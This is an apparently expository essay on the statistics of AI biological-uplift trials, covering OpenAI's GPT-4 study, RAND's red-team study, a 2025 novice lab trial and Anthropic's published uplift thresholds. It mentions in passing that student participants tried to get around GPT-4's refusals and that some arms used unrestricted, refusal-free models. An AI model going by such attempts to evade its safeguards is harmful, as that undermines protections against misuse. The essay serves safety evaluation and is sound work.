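This mistake is common enough that Gelman and Stern (2006) titled an article in *The American Statistician* "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant". In an earlier blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, Gelman mentions seeing it twice within a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. Two estimates may not differ significantly even when their p-values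 are far apart, not just when they fall narrowly on either side of 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

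The opposite mistake is to infer equal uplift from two null results, which can be far apart even when both fall short of the significance threshold. Neither group in the trial had a significant gain from GPT-4 after the Bonferroni correction, but the middle row is consistent with experts having gained 1.8 points more than students.

### Why a larger sample would not have settled the question

Even a precise estimate of the gap would not have shown whether expertise matters, because the two groups used different models. The experts had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, which often refused, and they spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. An AI classifier that also counted technical errors found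 a smaller difference, with 28 responses for the students and 17 for the experts.

The gap of 0.63 points is therefore the effect of the unrestricted model on experts minus the effect of the restricted model on students. It combines the effect of expertise with any reduction in the students' gain caused by refusals. If refusals didn't reduce the students' gain, expertise could account for the whole gap. If they reduced it by 0.63 points, the unrestricted model would have helped both groups equally. If they reduced it by a full point, the students would have gained 1.25 points from the unrestricted model, more than the experts did. A trial of 10,000 people would measure the gap very accurately but still not distinguish between these possibilities.

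About half the students also used LLMs every day outside the trial, while very few of the experts did. The students were older and better educated than planned, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general from this group, or from comparing it with the experts.

None of this affects the comparison within each group. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experts' gain is still a fair estimate of how much the unrestricted model helped experts, and the students' gain is a fair estimate of how much the standard model helped those students.

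The remedy is to test both groups on the same set of models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later test in which OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version that did not refuse. With this design, researchers can compare experts and novices on the same model and separately estimate how much refusals reduce uplift in each group. But the design splits participants into six cells instead of four, so a trial needs more people to keep the same precision.

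### Gary Marcus's critique

The best-known objection to the paper came from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, who argued that the paper should worry readers more than comfort them. Marcus mainly objected to the Bonferroni correction, writing that it exists to guard against a scientist trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting the one that worked. Marcus argued that this trial had an obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and that a single test of total accuracy would have answered it.

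Marcus is right that 50 corrected tests were a poor way to answer that question. But accuracy was one of five outcomes, and the one with the largest gain among experts. Choosing it as the main outcome after seeing the results makes the p-value too low. If the footnote relies on the same one-sided tests as the rest of the analysis, the two-sided p-value could be as high as 0.10. The footnote is a good reason to repeat the trial with more experts, but it does not establish that GPT-4 helped them. Marcus also called for a larger group of experts and one test that the researchers commit to in advance.

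Two of the supporting arguments are weaker. One is that, among experts, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10 on all five tasks, a level OpenAI treated as a possible cause for concern on each task. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Coin tosses are independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 arm happened to include a few more capable people, it would tend to do better on every task. If people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the GPT-4 arm averages higher on all five by luck is 1 in 6.

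The other argument concerns one of those tasks, in which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus suggested that GPT-4 had made experts four times more likely to succeed. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.35, and a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. A second success in the control arm would have halved the ratio. This was also one of ten comparisons, five for each group, and nobody had picked it out beforehand.

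The same figures are not grounds for reassurance. If GPT-4 raised experts' success rate from 4% to 16%, a trial would need roughly 95 experts in each arm to have 80% power to detect the increase, and OpenAI's trial had only 25. Marcus, too, noted that groups of 25 cannot rule out an important effect.

Marcus goes further than the data in arguing that non-experts are less of a worry because few of them reach the threshold of 8 out of 10, while experts really do seem to be helped. The number of students who reached the threshold shows how well they scored, not how much GPT-4 helped them. The students also used the version of the model that refused requests.

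### RAND's red-team study

Commentary on OpenAI's trial often paired it with a RAND Corporation study published the same month. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, assigned teams instead of individuals to conditions. Forty-five people worked in 15 teams of three, each role-playing a group planning a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams, four with only the internet and eight with the internet and one of two LLMs. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight specialists scored the plans on a 9-point scale for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined these scores into a viability score.

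Plans from teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams without one (p = 0.64). The 12 individual scores in the report give a 95% interval for the difference of −1.25 to 0.80 points. Teams without an LLM averaged 3.52, so the data are compatible with an LLM raising that average to about 4.3 or lowering it to about 2.3. One of the two models had a slightly positive estimate, with an interval of about −1.8 to 2.0 points.

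Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If the true difference were 1.0 point, about half of such studies would miss it. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times the sample, but detecting it with 80% power would take about 33 times as many teams.

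The study provides even less evidence about novices. Two of the three additional teams had little experience of either biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked lowest and third lowest of the 15. Both had access to an LLM, and no comparable team worked without one, so we can't tell whether the LLM helped them. The third additional team, which was highly experienced with LLMs, wrote the top-scoring plan, but apparently because its members read the scientific literature carefully, judging from chat logs and interviews. Only four specialists scored that plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

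The report concludes that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of LLMs available in summer 2023, but also that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The statistical comparison supports only the second, more cautious conclusion. For the first, Mouton and colleagues also relied on the chat logs, in which they found no information that gave the teams a meaningful advantage. The logs are useful evidence, but one of the models refused many detailed questions and its users used web searches instead. The logs therefore show how much help people got from a model with safeguards, which may be much less than the model could have given.

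OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter individual tasks might help explain why it saw signs of uplift when RAND had not. Statistically, no such explanation is needed, because both studies were too imprecise for their results to conflict.

### How "inconclusive" became "no effect"

OpenAI interpreted its results more cautiously than many who reported them. Cost, time and the hazard of exposing more people to the information limited the trial to 100 participants, and OpenAI warned that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It also noted that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, whereas in evaluating risk a false negative may be much more harmful. It took the gains, statistically significant or not, as a sign that the unrestricted model may help experts find information about biological threats.

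Its headline finding is harder to defend. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which is a claim about an upper bound. The upper end of the experts' interval is between 1.4 and 1.9 points, and OpenAI says in the same paper that nobody yet knows how large an increase would be dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) still lists OpenAI's finding as at most mild uplift, not significant after correction, in its table of past trials.

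News reports went further. Quartz wrote that, according to early research from OpenAI, GPT-4 doesn't pose a risk of helping people create biological threats. A newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, called the model no riskier than online search and welcomed the finding as an antidote to alarmism. It listed the gains for both groups but discounted them because they were not significant. VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* reported no significant improvement except a slight one in the students' accuracy, although the experts' gain was more than three times as large. A post about RAND's study in an online forum was similarly titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Even Walsh, who explains that more participants could have made the same differences significant, begins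 by saying both studies concluded that chatbots gave users no advantage.

Research papers can also move from finding no statistically significant uplift to claiming no meaningful uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence then available, correctly listed both trials as finding no statistically significant uplift, and acknowledged their small samples. But it concluded that access to information through current LLMs "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet alone. That conclusion depends on the trials, and neither had ruled out a meaningful increase. The paper also gave reasons for doubting the danger that do not depend on either trial, mainly that information is only one of many things an attacker needs.

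Reporting a test's power would make it harder to take this step without noticing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers who report a null result also report the test's power to detect the smallest effect that matters, and state whether the test was one-sided. If that effect was one point in both trials and σ was 1.5, OpenAI's corrected test had about a 23% chance of detecting such a gain in the experts' average accuracy, and RAND's comparison had about a 50% chance of detecting a one-point change in the viability of a plan.

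## How to read a null result and its subgroup tests: the 2025 novice laboratory trial

The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025, did physical laboratory work, whereas participants in the OpenAI and RAND studies only wrote answers or plans. The report includes a power calculation, two versions of the main analysis and a table of subgroup tests, so readers can check how strong a conclusion each null result supports.

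### The main result

Participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The treatment arm could use any mid-2025 model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

Three of the five tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

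| Task | Internet alone | LLMs plus internet | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 14 (−2 to 28) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

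Only nine people completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with LLMs and five of the 76 without (one-sided p = 0.76). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

With so few successes, a couple of people determine which arm looks better, as Active Site points out in its plain-language summary. If two more people in the LLM arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. For a significant result, 13 people in that arm would have had to succeed, a rate more than two and a half times the control arm's. Twelve would have given a p-value of 0.06.

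### Which effects the intervals exclude

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, so the result is strong evidence against a gain as large as 21.6 under the conditions of the trial. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That gain of 6.6 points is just inside the interval for the difference, and a ratio of 2 is well inside the interval for the ratio.

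Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would matter. The direct way to find out is to set that amount as a margin in advance and formally test whether the uplift is smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends such a test whenever a result is not significant.

The result did rule out the gain that many people had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 forecasters taken before the results were known: 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm, a gain of 15 percentage points. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk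 of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small reduction seems fair for somebody who had expected a gain of 15 points. But some of the surprise had nothing to do with AI. The median virologist had expected 30% of the internet arm to succeed, so the trial also showed them how hard the tasks are for beginners. The co-author writing for METR considers the trial very informative both because it provides this baseline and because the result surprised so many experts. The baseline is useful, but it describes only the control arm.

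The limit of 6.9 points also depends on how few novices could succeed in eight weeks. If 20% could complete the sequence unaided in a longer trial, doubling that rate would add 20 points. The interval for the ratio, which includes a doubling, is therefore a safer guide to what AI might do for people with more time.

### How the trial lost its power

The trial was large enough to detect the difference Hong and colleagues expected. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete the core sequence. A one-sided test needs about 75 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power, and they recruited slightly more.

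The estimates came from simulations based on a pilot. The simulations assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing a virus. The cell culture figure was nearly right, but only 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a virus. These errors compounded because the main outcome required success at all three tasks.

Low success rates make a difference in percentage points easier to measure, because a yes/no outcome varies less when nearly everyone fails. The standard error of the difference was about 4 points, compared with about 7 implied by the plan. But the effect that anyone could reasonably expect to find also shrank. The plan assumed that LLMs would multiply the success rate by about 2.15. Starting from the planned baseline of 18.8%, that adds 21.6 points, but starting from the actual 6.6% it adds fewer than 8.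 The trial's power to detect the same relative improvement was therefore about 35%, not 90%.

The trial would have had 80% power if the true success rate with LLMs had been about 21%, more than three times the rate without them. Many others shared the planners' optimism, but even if the median forecasts had been correct, the trial would have had roughly 70% power.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the trial was underpowered because so few people succeeded. This meets the recommendation in the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* to be clear about what an uplift experiment can and cannot show. The abstract doesn't mention the low power, though, and many readers will see only the abstract.

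### Power for a chosen effect and power for the observed effect

In the same discussion, Hong and colleagues recalculate power using the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other.) These odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.5% in the AI arm.

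Those figures look slightly too high. The trial used Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when successes are rare, and the power with that test is about 24% and 59%. By either calculation, the trial was more likely than not to miss a doubling of the odds.

A calculation like this is legitimate because the effect sizes, 2 and 3, do not come from the trial's own estimate. Researchers often calculate "observed power" instead, which is the power to detect an effect of the size they have just observed. This is circular because it assumes that the observed effect is the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals recommending power calculations after a trial, and showed that observed power adds nothing to the p-value.

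Observed power and the p-value both depend only on how many standard errors the estimate lies from zero, so either one can be converted into the other. A one-sided result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of 50%, because if the true effect sits right on the threshold of significance, half of all estimates fall above it. A non-significant result in such a test always has lower observed power, so no trial can report a null result with high observed power. In Active Site's trial, observed power would be below 5%, because the LLM arm did slightly worse and the test was only for improvement. This figure gives no information about whether the trial was large enough, since a trial of 15,000 people with the same p-value would have the same observed power.

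Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, compare two invented medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. In the first, a drug multiplies a risk by an estimated 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91. In the second, the estimate is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Observed power does not distinguish the two results, even though the first is compatible with the drug nearly doubling the risk and the second almost rules out any effect large enough to matter.

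Hoenig and Heisey extend the warning to power for a chosen effect when people use it to interpret a finished trial. A trial can have high power to detect an effect, return a null result and still not rule that effect out. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of just over 1 narrowly misses significance. The test had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, yet the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4, so 4 remains compatible with the data. The minimum detectable effect has the same limitation, because it describes the size of effect a trial was likely to detect. Only the confidence interval, which uses the actual result, can show what the trial has excluded.

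The interval can also be more informative than the power figures suggest. The trial had only moderate power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would multiply the success rate by about 2.65. But because the LLM arm did slightly worse than the control arm, the interval's upper limit is 2.62, just below that value, so the data still count against an effect that large.

### Cell culture and the two analysis sets

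Cell culture was the only core task that a fair number of participants completed, and the LLM arm did 13.6 points better on it. The statistical significance of that difference depends on which participants the analysis includes.

The full analysis set contains all 153 people and counts anyone who left early or missed too many sessions as failing. Its interval runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points, with a p-value of 0.059. The per-protocol set contains the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of these, 51 of 64 people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without. This is a gain of 17.2 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 31.8 and a p-value of 0.025.

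The two analyses differ in statistical significance, but their estimates are close, at 14 and 17 points, and their intervals largely overlap. Random assignment protects only the full set against selection bias, because access to an LLM might influence who stays to the end. The smaller analysis excluded 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other, including two in each arm who had succeeded at the task, so the selection probably did little harm.

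Other results for the same task also favored the LLM arm. It succeeded about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days) and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Timing can reveal a difference that a final count misses, because it distinguishes success in week four from success in week eight. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that LLM access "did improve" cell culture performance. That wording is slightly firmer than the result for the full set, but it describes the evidence better than "no significant uplift".

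Hong and colleagues used one-sided p-values and did not correct them for the number of tasks, because they considered each task a distinct skill. One result near 0.05 among several tests could reasonably be attributed to chance. In a misuse trial, though, leaving the p-values uncorrected avoids the problem with OpenAI's correction for 50 tests, which hid uplift.

### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps to see how far participants got. The completion rate was higher in the LLM arm for every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

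The results for the 22 steps depend on one another, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, and the same people attempted every task, as in OpenAI's trial.

A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached addresses the first of these problems. For each task separately, it gives a probability between 81% and 96% that LLMs helped people advance. Milestones that Hong and colleagues chose before the trial give weaker support. More people in the LLM arm reached them in three of four tasks, but no difference was significant.

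It is also unclear how much some of the steps measured. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. For DNA assembly, the original analysis credited 56 people in the LLM arm with requesting the correct materials. Many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and 27 people in the arm used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

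Choosing the materials takes reasoning, not manual skill, and mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. At least part of the failure was therefore due to the models of the time rather than a fixed limit on how much written advice can help a beginner.

### The pooled estimate

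Because no single task had enough successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five in a Bayesian model. The model starts with a range of plausible effects, called the prior, and updates it with the data to give a probability for each possible effect size. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

The trial's analysis uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that LLMs help to different but related degrees on different tasks, so each task's estimate also draws on results from the others. The model includes a skill level for each participant, so that five results from one person don't count as much as results from five people. For the core sequence, it estimates that LLMs multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same general kind, it estimates 1.42, with an interval from 0.74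 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

Pooling changed the best guess from a slight reduction to a modest gain, but it did not change the upper limit much. For a typical task that limit is 2.62, the same as for the main result. If the model's uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the published figures imply a probability of about 7% that LLMs more than doubled the success rate for the core sequence and about 13% for a typical task, so a doubling is unlikely but far from ruled out.

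The statistical model also has weaknesses. Hong and colleagues built it after seeing the data and chose among four versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying to produce a virus, so some could not attempt every task. The average effect across tasks could look modest even if LLMs helped greatly with one task and not at all with another.

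According to the trial's abstract, LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Active Site writes in its summary that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. Both are claims about an upper bound, and the trial supports them if a "large" effect means tripling the success rate or adding 15 percentage points, but not if it means doubling the rate.

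Outside readers have sometimes confused the trial's estimates. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a generally careful commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in step-by-step advancement. The 1.42 estimate is for success at a whole task, and a separate analysis covered the steps.

### What the subgroup tests could have found

Hong and colleagues report that their subgroup analyses "did not identify effect moderators". They tested whether the uplift depended on prior biology experience, prior experience with LLMs, or nonverbal reasoning, and added a test for the number of YouTube searches. All the tests used only the cell culture task, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

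The table in their report gives each interaction as a ratio of odds ratios. The ratio for biology experience is 0.68 per standard deviation. On average, LLMs multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. Taken at face value, these figures imply that less experienced people gained more, with an odds ratio of about 2.6 (1.8/0.68) for a person one standard deviation below average experience and about 1.2 (1.8 × 0.68) for a person one standard deviation above it.

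The estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.36 per standard deviation. The person below average and the person above average are two standard deviations apart, so comparing them requires squaring both limits, which gives 0.12 to 1.85. The more experienced person's odds ratio could be anywhere from about an eighth of the other's to nearly twice as large.

The method for finding the minimum detectable effect from an interval works here too, provided that the ratios are first converted to logarithms:

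1. The logarithms of 0.34 and 1.36 are −1.08 and 0.31, so the interval is 1.39 wide.
2. Multiplying the width by 0.71 gives 0.99.
3. Converting back from the logarithm, e^0.99 is about 2.7.

The test had 80% power only if each standard deviation of experience multiplied or divided the odds ratio by at least 2.7, which is larger than the average effect of LLMs on this task, an odds ratio of 1.8. If LLMs helped less experienced people more, a difference of that size would mean an odds ratio of nearly 5 for someone one standard deviation below average experience and about 0.7 for someone one standard deviation above it. The test was therefore likely to detect a difference only if LLMs greatly helped the first person and hindered the second.

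The other tests were no better.

| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios per SD (95% interval) | Interval across two SDs | Detectable ratio per SD (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.12 to 1.85 | 2.7 |
| LLM experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.08 to 1.35 | 2.8 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.15 to 5.2 | 3.5 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.07 to 2.7 | 3.6 |

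A null interaction does not show that uplift was the same for everyone. The estimate for LLM experience implies that LLMs tripled the odds of success for relatively inexperienced LLM users and did nothing for relatively experienced ones. There is no good reason to believe this, since the p-value is 0.12 and one would expect experienced users to benefit more, but the trial did not rule out a difference that large. A trial would need about 1,000 novices to have 80% power to detect an interaction as large as the one estimated for biology experience.

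Two of the four characteristics are also poor moderators, because a moderator should be measured before the trial. Participants took the reasoning test at the end, when only 127 remained. YouTube searches happened during the trial and may have depended on whether a participant had an LLM, since participants in the LLM arm ran fewer internet searches overall.

Higher reasoning scores significantly predicted success in the internet arm (odds ratio 1.95 per standard deviation, p = 0.02) but not in the LLM arm (1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost identical (p = 0.90 for the difference), so these results are not evidence that LLMs make reasoning ability matter less.

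Hong and colleagues read too much into the null result for amount of LLM use. They write that participants who used LLMs more did not perform better, and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and success. But each standard deviation of extra use was associated with an estimated 39% higher odds of success, and the interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, is compatible with heavy users doing far better. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

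### Why the tests provide no evidence about experts

The finding that "prior biology experience did not moderate the effect" does not show that experts would gain no more from AI than novices did, because nobody in the trial was an expert. The test compared people who had done almost nothing in a laboratory with people who had done slightly more. On a survey that scored experience from 0 to 30, the average was below 5, with a standard deviation also just under 5. About half of the average score came from pipetting, and the median score for cell culture, the only task in the subgroup tests, was zero.

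Suppose a trained biologist would score 25, which is more than four standard deviations above the trial's average. If we extrapolate the interval for biology experience that far, the biologist's odds ratio could be between less than a hundredth of the average novice's and almost four times as large. Even this range assumes that the benefit of AI changes at a constant rate from beginner to professional, which we can't confirm with data from beginners.

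Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, which might explain why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI while the novices in their trial gained little. It is plausible that the benefit of AI depends on expertise in this way, but testing for that interaction requires a trial that includes both experts and novices. Active Site has proposed repeating its method at other skill levels, such as PhD students.

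## How to decide in advance how much uplift would matter

The 95% interval for the novice laboratory trial's main result had an upper limit of 2.62 on the ratio scale, which excludes a fivefold increase in the success rate but not a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on the margin, which is the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision. The margin cannot be worked out from the trial's data.

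Researchers need to fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they can look at an interval that ends at 2.62, decide that only a tripling would matter, and conclude that the model is safe. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from Amazon, makes the general point that randomised trials are hard to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold in advance.

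### Working back from a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, how often and with what result. For a trial that measures one part of an attack, such as the laboratory work, the harm that AI adds each year is roughly:

attempts × uplift in the success rate × chance that the rest of the attack succeeds × harm per attack

The margin is the largest acceptable added harm divided by the other factors. The table calculates it for novices and experts. All the numbers are invented, including the tolerance of five expected deaths a year caused by each group.

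| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 2 |
| Chance that the rest of the attack succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added deaths per year for each percentage point of uplift | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Margin** | **5 points** | **25 points** |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | 40% |
| Success rate at the margin | 7% | 65% |
| Margin as a ratio | 3.5 | 1.6 |

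Novices need the smaller margin in percentage points because there are so many of them. If researchers used the experts' 25 points for everybody, they could clear a model that added almost 25 deaths a year through novices. The experts' margin is smaller as a ratio, though, because experts start from a much higher success rate.

The experts' margin also depends heavily on how much damage an expert could do. If an expert's attack would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the margin falls from 25 points to 2.5, below the novices' margin.

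This method ties the margin to harm and shows every assumption, so a critic can dispute the number of attempts without rejecting the whole calculation. But nobody knows these inputs well. If the number of novice attempts could be ten times higher or lower, the novices' margin could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 points. The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a capable AI system might encourage more people to try. A trial with recruited participants can't measure that effect.

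### Percentage points or ratios

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a ratio, U, as the main measure of harmful uplift: the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. It recommends designing trials to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, for example U ≥ 5, with at least 95% power at a significance threshold of 0.05.

The same ratio can mean very different amounts of added risk.

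| Success rate without AI | Rate after a gain of 5 points | Rate at U = 2 | Rate at U = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| 6.6% | 11.6% | 13.2% | 33% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% | impossible |

At a starting rate of 1%, a model would reach a margin of U = 2 by enabling one more person in 100 to succeed, but at 25% it could enable 20 more and still fall below the margin. If the threat model is based on the number of successful attackers, researchers should set the margin in percentage points, and can convert it to a ratio once they have a good estimate of the starting rate.

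A margin set in percentage points can also fail if it is large compared with any plausible success rate. The Amazon framework sets its margin at 10% of the range of the measure, or 10 percentage points for an estimated probability of success. In its biological scenario, the lowest average expert estimate of the chance that AI-assisted plans would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. On that estimate, uplift could not have reached the margin even if plans made without AI had no chance of success.

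When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite because its denominator is zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a sign that AI has created a new capability and calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the true unaided success rate is zero, but small control groups often have no successes by chance. Suppose 5% of people succeed with or without AI, and each arm has 25 people. In about one trial in five, nobody in the control arm succeeds and at least one person with AI does, so U is infinite even though AI made no difference.

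According to the framework, ratios also allow comparison between studies with different measures, including quality scores. This works only if zero on the scale means no performance. In RAND's study, teams without an LLM averaged 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 9, so U could not have exceeded 2.6. Doubling that score means reaching 7.04, but if RAND had numbered the same scale from 0 to 8, doubling would have meant reaching the equivalent of 6.04 on the original scale.

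### The thresholds that developers have published

A developer's own threshold is useful because the developer has committed to act on it, but there are few to choose from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

Anthropic publishes its thresholds in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that, according to its threat analysis, an uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

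No model could have reached the upper threshold, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold of 0.8 in "raw uplift", apparently the difference between the two scores, but that difference could not have exceeded 0.75.

The lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8, was reachable. The measured uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic sensibly judged too close to the threshold to rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger protections. The scores, reported as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%, support that caution. Even if the 13 points are the spread between individuals, the reading that makes the averages most precise, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the threshold.

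A threshold also depends on the scoring rules. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists an uplift of 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic later reported 1.53 for the same model under an updated rubric. A limit of 2.8 is therefore not equally strict under both rubrics.

For experts, Anthropic has used lower multiples and a count of critical failures. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important warning sign. The measured uplift was 1.97 times, and the average was 5.8 critical failures. The group with AI scored 0.668 out of 1, and a score of about 0.678 would have reached the uplift threshold.

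For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and then lowered the limit from 4.5 failures to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The group with AI averaged 6.6 failures, so the warning would not have been triggered under either limit. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that later model averaged 4.3 failures, which would have triggered the warning under the old limit but not the new one.

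Anthropic had a reason to change the limit, which it had already described as very conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. If the 18 possible failures occurred independently, fewer than 1% of protocols would have none at the old limit, an average of 4.5 failures. At the new limit, an average of 1.8, about 15% would have none, and more if some experts were much better than others. The new limit may therefore be reached only after a fair number of experts can already write a protocol with no critical failures. Whether that is too late depends on how many such experts might attack, which the average number of failures doesn't measure.

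A second trial of Opus 4.6 had a more basic problem, which was that its threshold required statistical significance. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists a creative research task and would consider the threshold met only if the difference between groups was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. People with AI scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Requiring full success is a reasonable margin, but requiring significance makes the threshold harder to meet simply because a trial is small. With ten people in each arm, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.25 standard deviations. The Amazon framework has the same weakness, because it requires a gain to exceed 10% of the scale and also be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

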